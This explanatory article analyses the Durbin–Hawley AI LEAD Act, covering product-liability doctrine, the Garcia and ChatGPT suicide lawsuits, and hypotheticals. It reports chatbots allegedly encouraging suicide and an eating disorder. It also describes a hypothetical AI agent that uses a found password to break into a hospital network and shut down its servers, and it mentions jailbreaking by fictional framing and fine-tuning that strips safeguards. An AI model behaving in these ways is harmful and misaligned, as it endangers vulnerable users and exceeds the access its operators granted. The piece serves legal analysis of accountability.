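# The AI LEAD Act: the Durbin–Hawley bill to make AI developers liable for defective products

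## What is the AI LEAD Act, and what legal problem is it meant to solve?

The AI LEAD Act is a United States Senate bill that would let people harmed by an artificial intelligence system sue its developer in federal court, under rules borrowed from defective-product law. Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It has not become law. In June 2026, the *AI LEAD Act* entry on the bill tracker WTFVote still listed no action after the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

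The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat every AI system as a product and give anyone harmed by one a federal cause of action, or legal ground to sue. A claimant could sue over careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. These rules are largely familiar to makers of physical products such as ladders, but the bill is new in applying them to software and in doing so by federal statute.

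### Product liability before the bill

Under product liability law, those who make or sell a product must pay for harm caused by its defects. State judges developed most of this law case by case, and Congress wrote very little of it, so it differs from state to state. Judges often rely on the Restatements, which are summaries of the law published by a private group of judges, scholars and lawyers. In 1976, for example, Florida's Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's rule on defective products and extended it to injured bystanders. In 1994, it extended the rule to companies that lease products to others.

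A person injured by a product can usually sue in negligence or strict liability. In negligence, the claimant must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker is liable for a defective product however careful it was, so the dispute is about the state of the product rather than the maker's conduct. If a bottle of soda explodes in a customer's hand, the bottler pays even if it inspected every bottle with the best equipment on the market.

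Lawyers sort product defects into three types. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a loose wire in one toaster out of ten thousand. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every unit has it, and it makes the product not reasonably safe. To prove a design defect, claimants must often identify a safer design the maker could reasonably have adopted, known as a reasonable alternative design. The third type, failure to warn, means not giving users adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

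Strict liability has the most effect in manufacturing defect cases. In design and warning cases, many courts ask what risks the maker could have foreseen and what else it could reasonably have done, which is close to a negligence test. Nearly all disputes over AI are about design and warnings, because every user of a given chatbot gets much the same software.

### Why software fits badly

Strict liability requires a product, and the law developed around physical objects. The rule that Florida adopted gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. A later Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, but can include other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products, as Judge Anne Conway recounted in the leading chatbot ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). On this view,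 bad advice does not make a book a defective product, though a toxic binding can. One court rejected a mother's claim that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. Another declined to extend strict liability to the text and pictures of Dungeons & Dragons.

Technology companies also argue that an app is a continuing service, not a product. Service providers must take reasonable care but are not normally strictly liable. Social media companies raised this defence when families sued over addictive use. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), the plaintiffs responded by challenging particular features, such as endless-scroll feeds and missing age checks, rather than what other users had posted. Courts reached different conclusions. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state allowed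 claims over specific functions of social media platforms. In 2022 a Florida trial court had treated the Lyft app as a product, after a plaintiff alleged that it distracted the driver who hit them.

Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, also shields online services from most liability for content supplied by others. It clearly protects a forum that hosts a stranger's post, but its application to a chatbot is much less clear because the company's own model writes the reply, though in response to a user's prompt. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal had earlier proposed amending Section 230 to remove the doubt, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*. The AI LEAD Act does not amend the provision.

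### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app where people chat with bots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months and that its chatbots drew him into sexual role play. She also alleged that one chatbot posed as a licensed therapist and that another urged him to come home to it moments before his death. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, alleging that Google supplied the computing infrastructure and knew the underlying technology was dangerous.

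The defendants asked the federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case. In May 2025, Judge Conway let every claim proceed except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so her ruling did not address what had caused the boy's death.

Conway separated the complaint's allegations into two groups to decide whether the app was a product. Some concerned what the characters had told Garcia's son about sex and suicide. Others were that the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report trouble or exclude indecent material, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product for claims that arose from these defects in its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that although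 the conversations may have caused the harm, the alleged design defects had made them possible.

Much depends on that last step, and it is not clear how widely it applies. A missing age check is easy to separate from what a chatbot writes, but a tendency to flatter the user is not. Developers produce that tendency through choices in training, which looks like design, yet it reaches the user only as words. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, an analysis from the large law firm Morrison Foerster, predicted that plaintiffs' lawyers would keep testing this distinction.

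The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech, which Character Technologies contended its users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she wrote that it had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case about whether any human makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

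Conway postponed the question of whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output rather than ruling that it doesn't. Free-speech advocates still objected. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the civil liberties group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also faults the ruling. Their complaint has some force, because people who read ChatGPT's answers get ideas from them whether or not anyone intended those ideas.

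The parties settled, so no higher court reviewed the order. A trial judge's order does not bind other judges, and this one applied Florida law. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman warned that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the litigation now concerns ChatGPT. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and became his suicide coach. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company replies that he had thought about suicide for years, consulted other sources including a suicide forum, got around the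 safeguards by pretending to write about a character, and received more than a hundred suggestions to contact crisis services. None of these arguments depends on whether ChatGPT is a product, so a court that settled that question for the Raines would still have to decide what caused their son's death.

In early 2026 a California judge brought their case and others from around the state into a single proceeding, named *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted twelve cases, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted thirteen. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Progress has been slow, and in August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman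 was still settling which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Federal courts are also hearing such cases. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

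State governments have since sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight mainly accuse the company of falsely claiming its products were safe, and secondarily of collecting children's data without proper consent. A state can make a case of deception without proving that ChatGPT is a product, so courts may decide these suits without answering the question that *Garcia* left open. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in the same week as the eight states.

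### The hearing of September 2025

On 16 September 2025, thirteen days before the bill was introduced, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Hawley chaired the subcommittee, and Durbin was its senior Democrat. A Texas mother who had also sued Character Technologies testified as Jane Doe. Her son had survived but was living in a residential treatment centre under constant monitoring.

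Much of their testimony in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) concerned the difficulty of suing. Doe said Character Technologies had forced her family into private arbitration, citing a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15 that capped the company's liability at $100. Garcia said the company had called her son's last messages confidential trade secrets and that she had not been allowed to read them. Raine accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing into one week to beat competitors to market. Hawley said he had invited company representatives but none came.

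Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act in his opening statement. He recalled his long campaign against the tobacco industry and argued that the quickest remedy was to give victims "a day in court". He said he knew as a former trial lawyer how fast that gets a company's attention.

### The findings and the case for liability

The bill opens with six findings, statements that Congress would formally adopt as its reasons for acting:

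1. AI systems are products that shift decisions and responsibility from people to software, often without direct human oversight.
2. They have harmed people and businesses and will do so again; the example is that multiple teenagers died "after being exploited by an artificial intelligence chatbot".
3. Unpredictable liability endangers public safety and the finances of individuals and industries, small businesses above all.
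4. Product liability law can reward safety, give developers and deployers certainty, and keep the country competitive.
5. A federal framework will remove barriers to interstate commerce and protect individuals' due process rights.
6. The bill sets guidelines for product liability "without implicating expressive speech".

The first and last of these track the two main defences in *Garcia*. The bill's definitions would settle the first, at least for claims under the statute. Congress cannot settle the last by statute, because a court that concludes a particular claim punishes protected speech will not be bound by a congressional finding to the contrary.

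The sponsors' reasoning is mostly in the fourth finding. In a one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, they argued that AI companies often put speed to market ahead of safe design, and that innovation and safety are compatible. A developer that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them and can choose how. That flexibility suits a technology that changes faster than regulators can write rules. In the announcement, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley argued that parents should be able to sue the maker of an AI system, just as they can sue the maker of a defective toy car.

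Some of the witnesses had asked for requirements that the bill does not include. Doe wanted safety testing and outside certification before release, and Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wanted mandatory testing alongside liability. Without these requirements, the bill's effect on design depends on whether developers expect claimants to win, and the causation dispute in *Raine* suggests that winning may be hard.

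The second finding can be criticized for presenting as fact what the plaintiffs had yet to prove. In September 2025 no court had found a chatbot's maker liable for a death. *Garcia* had survived a motion to dismiss, and the Raines had filed their complaint only a month before. Legislatures do not have to wait for verdicts, and claimants would still have to prove harm and its cause, but "exploited by" asserts much more than the courts had established. That seems not to have changed by 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The closest jury verdicts came in March 2026, when juries in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, as Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms*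 (2026) noted.

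## What would an injured person have to prove against a developer?

A claimant could sue a developer on any of four grounds and would need to prove only one. Section 101 of the U.S. Senate bill lists them, using terms that section 3 defines. Most of the wording closely follows the Restatements and a model statute for state legislatures, so decades of cases about products such as bottles and machinery show how courts have interpreted many of the phrases. But no court has interpreted the bill itself, so any account of how it would apply to a chatbot is only an interpretation of the text.

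### AI systems, design and harm

The bill counts software as an AI system if it can make or facilitate predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions, and if it uses machine learning, statistical or symbolic models, or "other algorithmic or computational methods" that affect actions or decisions. All software uses computational methods, so the second condition excludes very little. The definition covers ChatGPT, but also a spam filter, a bank's credit-scoring formula and quite possibly a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. The bill's long title refers to "advanced" AI products, but the definition omits that word. The bill doesn't exempt hobbyists. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a new law on defective products, also covers software but exempts free and open-source programs that people develop or supply outside a business.

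*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a commentary by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces the bill in part to the *Product Liability Act*, a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of state legislators and businesses. The model statute defines a product's design as its intended or known characteristics, plus the usual result of the process that makes it. The Senate bill keeps this definition and adds the choice of training data, training, testing, auditing, fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product".

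These additions matter because developers choose a language model's data and training method but don't write its behaviour line by line. Without the additions, a developer could argue that a habit nobody chose was not part of the design. They also bear on the problem that *Garcia* left open, because under the bill a chatbot's tendency to flatter people would count as design, though the First Amendment defence would remain. The drafting is awkward because the definition starts with "intended or known" characteristics and then includes unexpected ones, so developers could dispute what it covers.

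Harm under the bill includes death, illness, physical injury and damage to property other than the product. It also includes financial or reputational injury, mental anguish, emotional distress, and "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person". This definition is much broader than those in the bill's models. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second), the 1965 rule on strict liability, covers only physical harm to people and their property. ALEC's act has no category for financial or reputational injury, and it bars claims for emotional harm unless a physical injury or illness came with it. The EU directive covers psychological damage only if it is medically recognised. Under the Senate bill, a job applicant whom a screening tool wrongly labelled a thief could bring a product claim for lost wages and damage to their reputation.

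Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who follows technology and product liability, objected in December 2025 that this expansion raises more questions than it answers, including what a distortion of behaviour is and how anyone would show it. Her objection is fair. Judges already use the "highly offensive" test in privacy cases, but the bill offers no way to tell distortion from ordinary persuasion. An app that repeatedly reminds people to practise Spanish can change their behaviour too. The vagueness matters less in the suits over teenagers' deaths, because death is a harm under any definition.

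### The four grounds

The claimant must prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely true than not. Every ground also requires the defect to be a proximate cause of the harm, which is a cause close enough to the harm for the law to hold someone responsible. The bill says "a" proximate cause, so the defect need not be the only one.

| Ground | What the claimant must prove, besides cause and harm | Must the developer have been careless? |
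|---|---|---|
| Negligent design | The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design | Yes |
| Negligent failure to warn | The developer failed to take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings | Yes |
| Breach of express warranty | The developer made a specific statement or promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it | No |
| Strict liability | When sold or distributed, the product was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse | No |

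For a **negligent design** claim, the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design and prove that it could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This wording is nearly identical to section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), which the American Law Institute approved in 1997. In *Restatement Third, Torts* (Henderson, Patterson and colleagues, 1997), James Henderson, one of the Restatement's two drafters, called section 2(b) by far its most controversial provision. For AI, an alternative may be easy to name, such as the same model with a stricter filter, but proving that the filter would have prevented the injury is harder.

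A claimant doesn't have to show a safer alternative design if the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable", a phrase the bill leaves undefined, as Leake & Andersson note. The phrase comes from a comment to the Restatement (Third), which the American Law Institute added after a plaintiffs' lawyer proposed it in 1994. Supporters had in mind products such as egregiously dangerous toys, which have so little use that a safer version isn't worth looking for. Toke (1996), in *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs*, wanted the comment removed. Toke found that courts had condemned whole categories of product only three times and that legislatures overrode all three decisions, and warned that the exception might eventually displace the rule requiring an alternative design. The bill would make the exception in this comment binding law. A chatbot built to act out sexual scenes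 with children would be an obvious candidate, but a general assistant that sometimes gives terrible advice would not, because it has plenty of other uses.

**Failure to warn.** The claimant must prove that the developer failed to warn adequately of a risk that it knew about, or should have foreseen given the science of the time. A warning is adequate if a reasonably prudent person would have given it and an ordinary user could understand it. The developer need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious to the user, but if the user is under 18, the court must presume that the risk was not obvious. Presumptions can normally be rebutted, so the developer could still try to prove that a particular 17-year-old understood the danger. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) therefore overstates the rule in calling the defence "unavailable"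 against minors.

The bill measures the developer's knowledge at the moment the product "left the developer's control". That test works for a ladder, but a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers arguably never leaves the developer's control, and the developer may alter it every few weeks. A court could treat each new version, or even each conversation, as a new release, which would oblige the developer to keep its warnings current. But the bill has no equivalent of the Restatement (Third)'s separate duty to warn customers after a sale. Barnes & Thornburg see a similar difficulty in identifying a defect "at the time of sale" in a system that goes on learning. The EU directive addresses this by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning and, where the manufacturer keeps control of the product, to judge it as of the moment that control ends.

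**Express warranty.** The Senate bill copies the definition of an express warranty in ALEC's act almost exactly, but drops the act's requirement that the claimant, or someone acting for them, reasonably relied on a statement about safety. As written, the bill could let a claimant win a claim based on a promise they never read.

The bill's strict liability ground is section 402A with small changes. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints the 1965 text, and the bill repeats its key phrases, including "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" and the rule that a maker can be liable even after taking "all possible care". The bill requires a product to be both defective and unreasonably dangerous, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary describes the ground as covering products that are either. The bill extends the old rule to foreseeable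 misuse and drops the condition that the defendant be in the business of selling such products. A developer is not strictly liable if a deployer's substantial modification was the sole cause of the harm.

This would change little in much of the country. Toke cited a late-1980s count in which thirty-seven states had adopted section 402A, seven had adopted variations, and five, including Michigan and Virginia, did not recognise strict product liability.

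### Must a strict liability claimant show a safer design?

The text is unclear about whether the alternative-design rule applies to strict liability or negligence claims. The rule covers a claim that a product is "unreasonably dangerous because of a defective design", which sounds like strict liability. But it cites subsection (a)(1), the negligent design ground, where the words "unreasonably dangerous" do not appear.

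The cross-reference is probably the better guide, because elsewhere the drafters cited the strict liability ground by its own number when they meant it, and they could have done so here. Oddly, on that reading, a claimant would have to prove that a safer design existed when alleging carelessness but not when alleging strict liability, so lawyers would plead strict liability.

A court would still need some test of what makes a product defective. Under the consumer expectations test in the comments to section 402A, a product must be more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Whiskey contaminated with fusel oil is defective under this test, but good whiskey is not, although it makes people drunk. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have abolished or restricted the test in favour of weighing a design's risks against its benefits.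 Henderson thought consumer expectations too vague to decide a design case, and it is hard to say what an ordinary person expects of a product as new as a chatbot. A judge who weighs risks and benefits instead will usually want to know what else the developer could have built, so an injured person might in practice still have to show an alternative design, even if the statute does not require it.

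### Do the proof rules favour claimants?

Lanphear argued that two of the bill's rules of proof favour claimants. One lets a court infer a defect from circumstances, without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. In her view, this favours claimants more than the usual state rule, which requires them to rule out other reasonable explanations.

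The wording matches section 3 of the Restatement (Third), with "covered product" in place of "product". Henderson wrote that case law in every jurisdiction lets a claimant prove a defect without identifying its type. But some courts apply the principle more strictly than the wording suggests. In *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, Steenson (1998) considered Minnesota's law the same as section 3, yet described a woman there who lost her case after a deodorant bottle broke in her hand. She still had the bottle and had not asked an expert to examine it. So Lanphear has a point about how courts apply the rule, but the bill's drafters did not invent the generous wording.

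She also complains that nobody knows what "ordinarily" happens with a large model, because results depend on the training data, the guardrails and the prompt. This is true, but it mostly hurts claimants, who have to prove what ordinarily happens. The rule's placement also hurts them, because the bill attaches it only to negligent design, while courts use section 3 mostly when a manufacturing defect makes a product fail catastrophically. It is also unclear from the text whether a claimant who relies on the inference must still produce an alternative design.

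Under the noncompliance rule, which Lanphear called biased, a court must deem a product that breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation defective with respect to the risks that the law was meant to reduce. If the product obeys the law, the court may take that into account but can still find a defect. This rule also comes from the Restatement (Third), whose section 4 is almost identical. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, an article in a Michigan law journal, describes the same asymmetry as long-standing common law, in which courts treat a breach of safety standards as negligence in itself but compliance only as evidence.

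States vary. One state law listed in the American Tort Reform Association's *Product Liability* creates only rebuttable presumptions, which can favor either side. Pennsylvania is harsher on manufacturers, and Justice Mundy (2023), announcing the state Supreme Court's judgment, concluded that evidence of compliance remains inadmissible there in strict liability cases. Lanphear's charge of bias applies more to American product law in general than to this bill.

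Her comparison of the rule with the EU directive, which applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, was stronger. Under the directive, breach of a mandatory safety requirement creates a presumption of defect that the manufacturer may rebut. The Senate bill gives the developer no chance to rebut. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the directive also defines a defective product as one that lacks the safety the law requires. An American claimant who relied on the rule would also still have to prove carelessness, since it applies only to the two negligence grounds, whereas the directive does not require fault at all. European courts must also order manufacturers to disclose relevant evidence to a claimant with a plausible case. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume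 one unless the manufacturer rebuts it. The Senate bill has neither rule. Overall, the directive makes claims easier to prove than the bill does, although it compensates fewer kinds of harm.

### A teenager and a companion chatbot

In a hypothetical case, a 15-year-old boy spends four months talking to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend. He signed up with a false birth date, which the app never checked. When he mentions that he is skipping meals, the bot praises his self-control and suggests smaller portions. He is later hospitalized with an eating disorder. The developer had tuned the model to keep people talking, its own tests had shown the model encouraging harmful plans, and it had described the product as safe for teenagers on its app store page.

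On negligent design, the boy's lawyers have good evidence of carelessness, because training and testing are both part of design. As an alternative design, they could propose a version that responds to talk of starving with a helpline, particularly if a competitor already sells one. Causation is harder to prove, because the developer will reply, much as OpenAI has in *Raine*, that the boy was ill before he opened the app. He doesn't have to show that the app was the only cause, but he needs evidence that it made him worse. The inference rule is little help, since eating disorders do not ordinarily result from defective software.

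On the warning claim, the company's tests prove that it knew of the risk, and the boy's age creates the presumption that the risk was not obvious to him. It would be harder to prove that a warning would have made a difference, because a boy who lied about his birthday to get in might have clicked past it. His lawyers would do better to argue that the company should have warned parents.

The app store page may be the injured person's best evidence because it calls the product "safe for teenagers." That is a positive statement about the product, though the developer will dismiss it as sales talk too vague to count as a warranty. The injured person need not show that he read the statement or that the developer was careless.

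Under strict liability the developer's precautions are no defence, and entering a false birth date is highly foreseeable misuse. The dispute would be over whether the bot was defective. People expect a companion app to be agreeable, but not to coach a child in starving himself, so the boy has a decent case under the consumer expectations test. On the more likely reading of the bill, he could make that case without showing an alternative design, but he would still have to prove that the defect caused his harm.

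### An agent that disables a hospital

The bill's findings mention a chatbot, but its grounds for liability apply equally to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers on their own. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley argued at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the makers of such agents should be responsible if the agents "crash a hospital ER". By then, AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their models hacked outside systems, including government websites.

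Suppose a delivery company buys an AI agent to speed up its booking software. The agent comes across a password, uses it to enter a hospital's network and shuts down the servers. Ambulances divert to other hospitals, and a stroke patient reaches treatment an hour late and suffers lasting brain damage.

In some ways her case is easier than the boy's. Unless somebody told the agent to break into a stranger's network, the break-in looks like something that ordinarily happens because of a defect, so the inference rule might work. She can easily describe alternative designs, such as one that requires a person's approval before the agent uses a new password. The agent's behaviour was unexpected, but the term "design" includes unexpected behaviours, and after the disclosures of 2026 a developer would struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. It does not matter that she never used the product,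 because the bill refers only to a claimant, whereas Section 402A refers to harm to a "user or consumer". If the developer promised the delivery company that the agent would stay within its assigned systems, she could also try to rely on that promise, since the bill does not limit warranty claims to the customer who received the warranty.

The injured person's case is weakest on causation, because many steps separate the agent's conduct from the injury. The developer will blame the hospital for having no backup, and a court would have to decide whether the agent's conduct was still a proximate cause. The hospital itself may be unable to sue. Although Section 101 is headed "harm to business or consumer", the list of those who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general but not companies.

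Suppose the developer never sold the agent, and it got into the hospital during a test inside the developer's own company. The bill's definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system for their own use. But strict liability depends on the product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution", the alternative-design rule contains the same phrase, and the warning rule refers to the time when the product left the developer's control. A model that nobody outside the company has received may never have been sold or distributed, or have left the developer's control.

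The patient could argue that giving the model to employees is a form of distribution. She could also call the design manifestly unreasonable, which would free her from the alternative-design rule and its timing requirement. A court might sympathise, since otherwise the words about a developer's own use would have much less effect. Still, the more natural reading leaves internal models outside strict liability and makes negligent design difficult to prove. The EU directive avoids this problem because it also covers products that a business puts into service without marketing them, and it treats anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer.

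*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had since introduced a separate bill to make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Roll Call described Hawley's plan as holding AI companies liable for reckless design, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

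## Who could sue whom, and how would the bill fit with existing law?

The four grounds apply to developers. The bill calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a deployer, from a hospital running a diagnostic model to a teenager chatting with a bot. Deployers usually owe nothing. Section 102 of the U.S. Senate bill makes a deployer liable as a developer only if it makes a substantial modification to the system, or if it intentionally misuses the system, contrary to its intended use, and the misuse is "the proximate cause" of harm. A use that the developer intended is neither modification nor misuse. If the developer never specified a use, the court infers one from the target market and the manner of distribution.

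In July 2026 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using it to generate child sexual abuse material. It was the first such case, and xAI was itself facing suits that held the company responsible, as Stanciuc reported in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). Under the bill, both the man and xAI could be liable. The man, if the allegation is true, is a deployer who misused the product. But a user's misuse doesn't release the developer, since strict liability covers misuse that the developer could reasonably have foreseen. The same rule matters for *Raine*, where OpenAI blamed the death on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. Against a strict liability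 claim under the bill, that defense would depend on whether the use was unforeseeable.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its learned parameters for anyone to run and alter. The company fine-tunes the model, training it further on romantic dialogue, and sells the result as a companion app that harms a user.

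Turning a general assistant into a companion probably changes its purpose, which is one half of the definition of a substantial modification. The other half is harder to meet, because the developer must have neither authorised the change nor reasonably anticipated it when the model left its control. Developers publish their models largely so that other people can adapt them. A licence that forbade companion apps might not help, because a developer can anticipate that people will ignore it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration that fine-tuning could strip the safeguards from Llama-2, an open-weight model, and from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. Few developers could now say they did not anticipate that kind of tampering.

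A developer who expects fine-tuning probably stays exposed to strict liability, because it loses the substantial-modification defence. It is not automatically liable, though, because the claimant must still prove that the model was defective when the developer distributed it. The developer will answer that it released a decent general assistant and somebody else turned it into a harmful companion chatbot. The claimant's best reply is that a model whose safeguards can be removed with little effort was defective from the start.

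The company that did the fine-tuning looks oddly well protected, since the more predictable its change, the weaker the case against it under section 102. A plaintiff might still be able to sue it as a developer, because the bill counts fine-tuning as part of a product's design and anyone who "designs" a system is a developer. That reading gives the sensible result, but if all fine-tuners were developers, the bill would have little need to include people who "substantially modify" a system in the same definition, so a court could go either way.

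The EU's AI Act, a separate law from its product liability directive, draws a similar line but requires a record of what the provider planned. As *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains, retraining a high-risk system is a substantial modification only if the original provider did not foresee or plan it in its initial conformity assessment. The provider describes planned changes in its technical documentation, which a court can consult. The Senate bill requires no such record, so the parties would argue afterwards about what the developer had anticipated. Hacker and Holweg's 2025 proposal, summarised in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), would instead sort changes by technique. Minor fine-tuning and new system prompts (standing instructions to the model) would be insubstantial, while heavier fine-tuning and jailbreaking would be substantial. Technique is irrelevant under the Senate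 bill, so months of retraining for an expected purpose would not be a substantial modification, but a short system prompt that gave the model an unexpected purpose might be.

### When a deployer stands in for the developer

A deployer that neither changed nor misused the product can still have to pay damages. Section 302 allows a court to hold the deployer liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is not a party to the case because the developer is beyond the court's jurisdiction, is insolvent, or "cannot otherwise be made to answer for the harm". If a clinic uses a triage chatbot from a start-up that has since gone bankrupt, an injured patient could sue the clinic for the start-up's careless design.

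The court must dismiss the deployer on request if the developer is a party, is within the court's jurisdiction and can pay any likely judgment, and if the deployer is not itself liable under section 102. The deployer therefore stays in the case if the developer has too little money to pay.

A deployer that pays for the developer's fault may recover the money, with legal costs, from the developer. This right is worth little in practice, because the deployer pays in the developer's place only when the developer can't be reached or has no money, and the deployer will have the same trouble collecting. Business buyers would have good reason to choose rich domestic suppliers or insist on insurance, which is hard on start-ups. The rule also has no exception for consumers, who are deployers when they use a system for themselves. A court "may" hold a deployer liable but doesn't have to, and hopefully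 judges will use that discretion to spare somebody whose free app hurt a neighbour.

### A $1 million harm, split 70/30

If the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This phrase seems to combine two different rules. Under joint and several liability, the claimant can ordinarily collect the whole sum from either defendant, which must then recover the other's share. Several liability means that each defendant owes only its own share.

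Suppose a jury finds the developer 70% responsible and the deployer 30% responsible for a $1 million harm. If "for the portion" controls, the developer owes $700,000 and the deployer $300,000, and "jointly and" has no effect. If "jointly and severally" controls, the claimant can collect the full $1 million from either, and "for the portion" has no effect. A lawyer could give both phrases effect by arguing that a death cannot be divided, so each defendant's conduct caused all of it and each one's portion is the full $1 million, while a harm with separable parts would be split. But elsewhere section 302 refers to a deployer "at fault for a portion of the harm", which sounds like a percentage.

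The sponsors' section-by-section summary, from the Senate Judiciary Committee, omits the limit and describes plain joint and several liability. The bill's text should prevail over the summary, and the more natural reading of that text is that each liable party pays its own share.

The difference only matters when one party can't pay. If the developer is insolvent and therefore absent from the suit, the stand-in rule can make the deployer liable for the developer's $700,000 share. No equivalent rule makes the developer stand in for the deployer. If the deployer can't pay, whether the claimant can collect the deployer's $300,000 share from the developer depends on how a judge reads one phrase.

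### Claimants, remedies and contract terms

Individuals, their legal representatives, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue in federal court. The sponsors' one-page summary refers to "private actors", which would include companies, but the bill's text does not list companies. The bill allows damages and restitution on behalf of individuals, injunctions, and reasonable lawyers' fees, which American litigants otherwise usually pay themselves.

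Attorneys general could also seek any other relief they consider appropriate. That might include orders like those Florida has requested in an existing suit, which would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The bill would give such requests a federal basis, though a judge would still decide whether to grant them.

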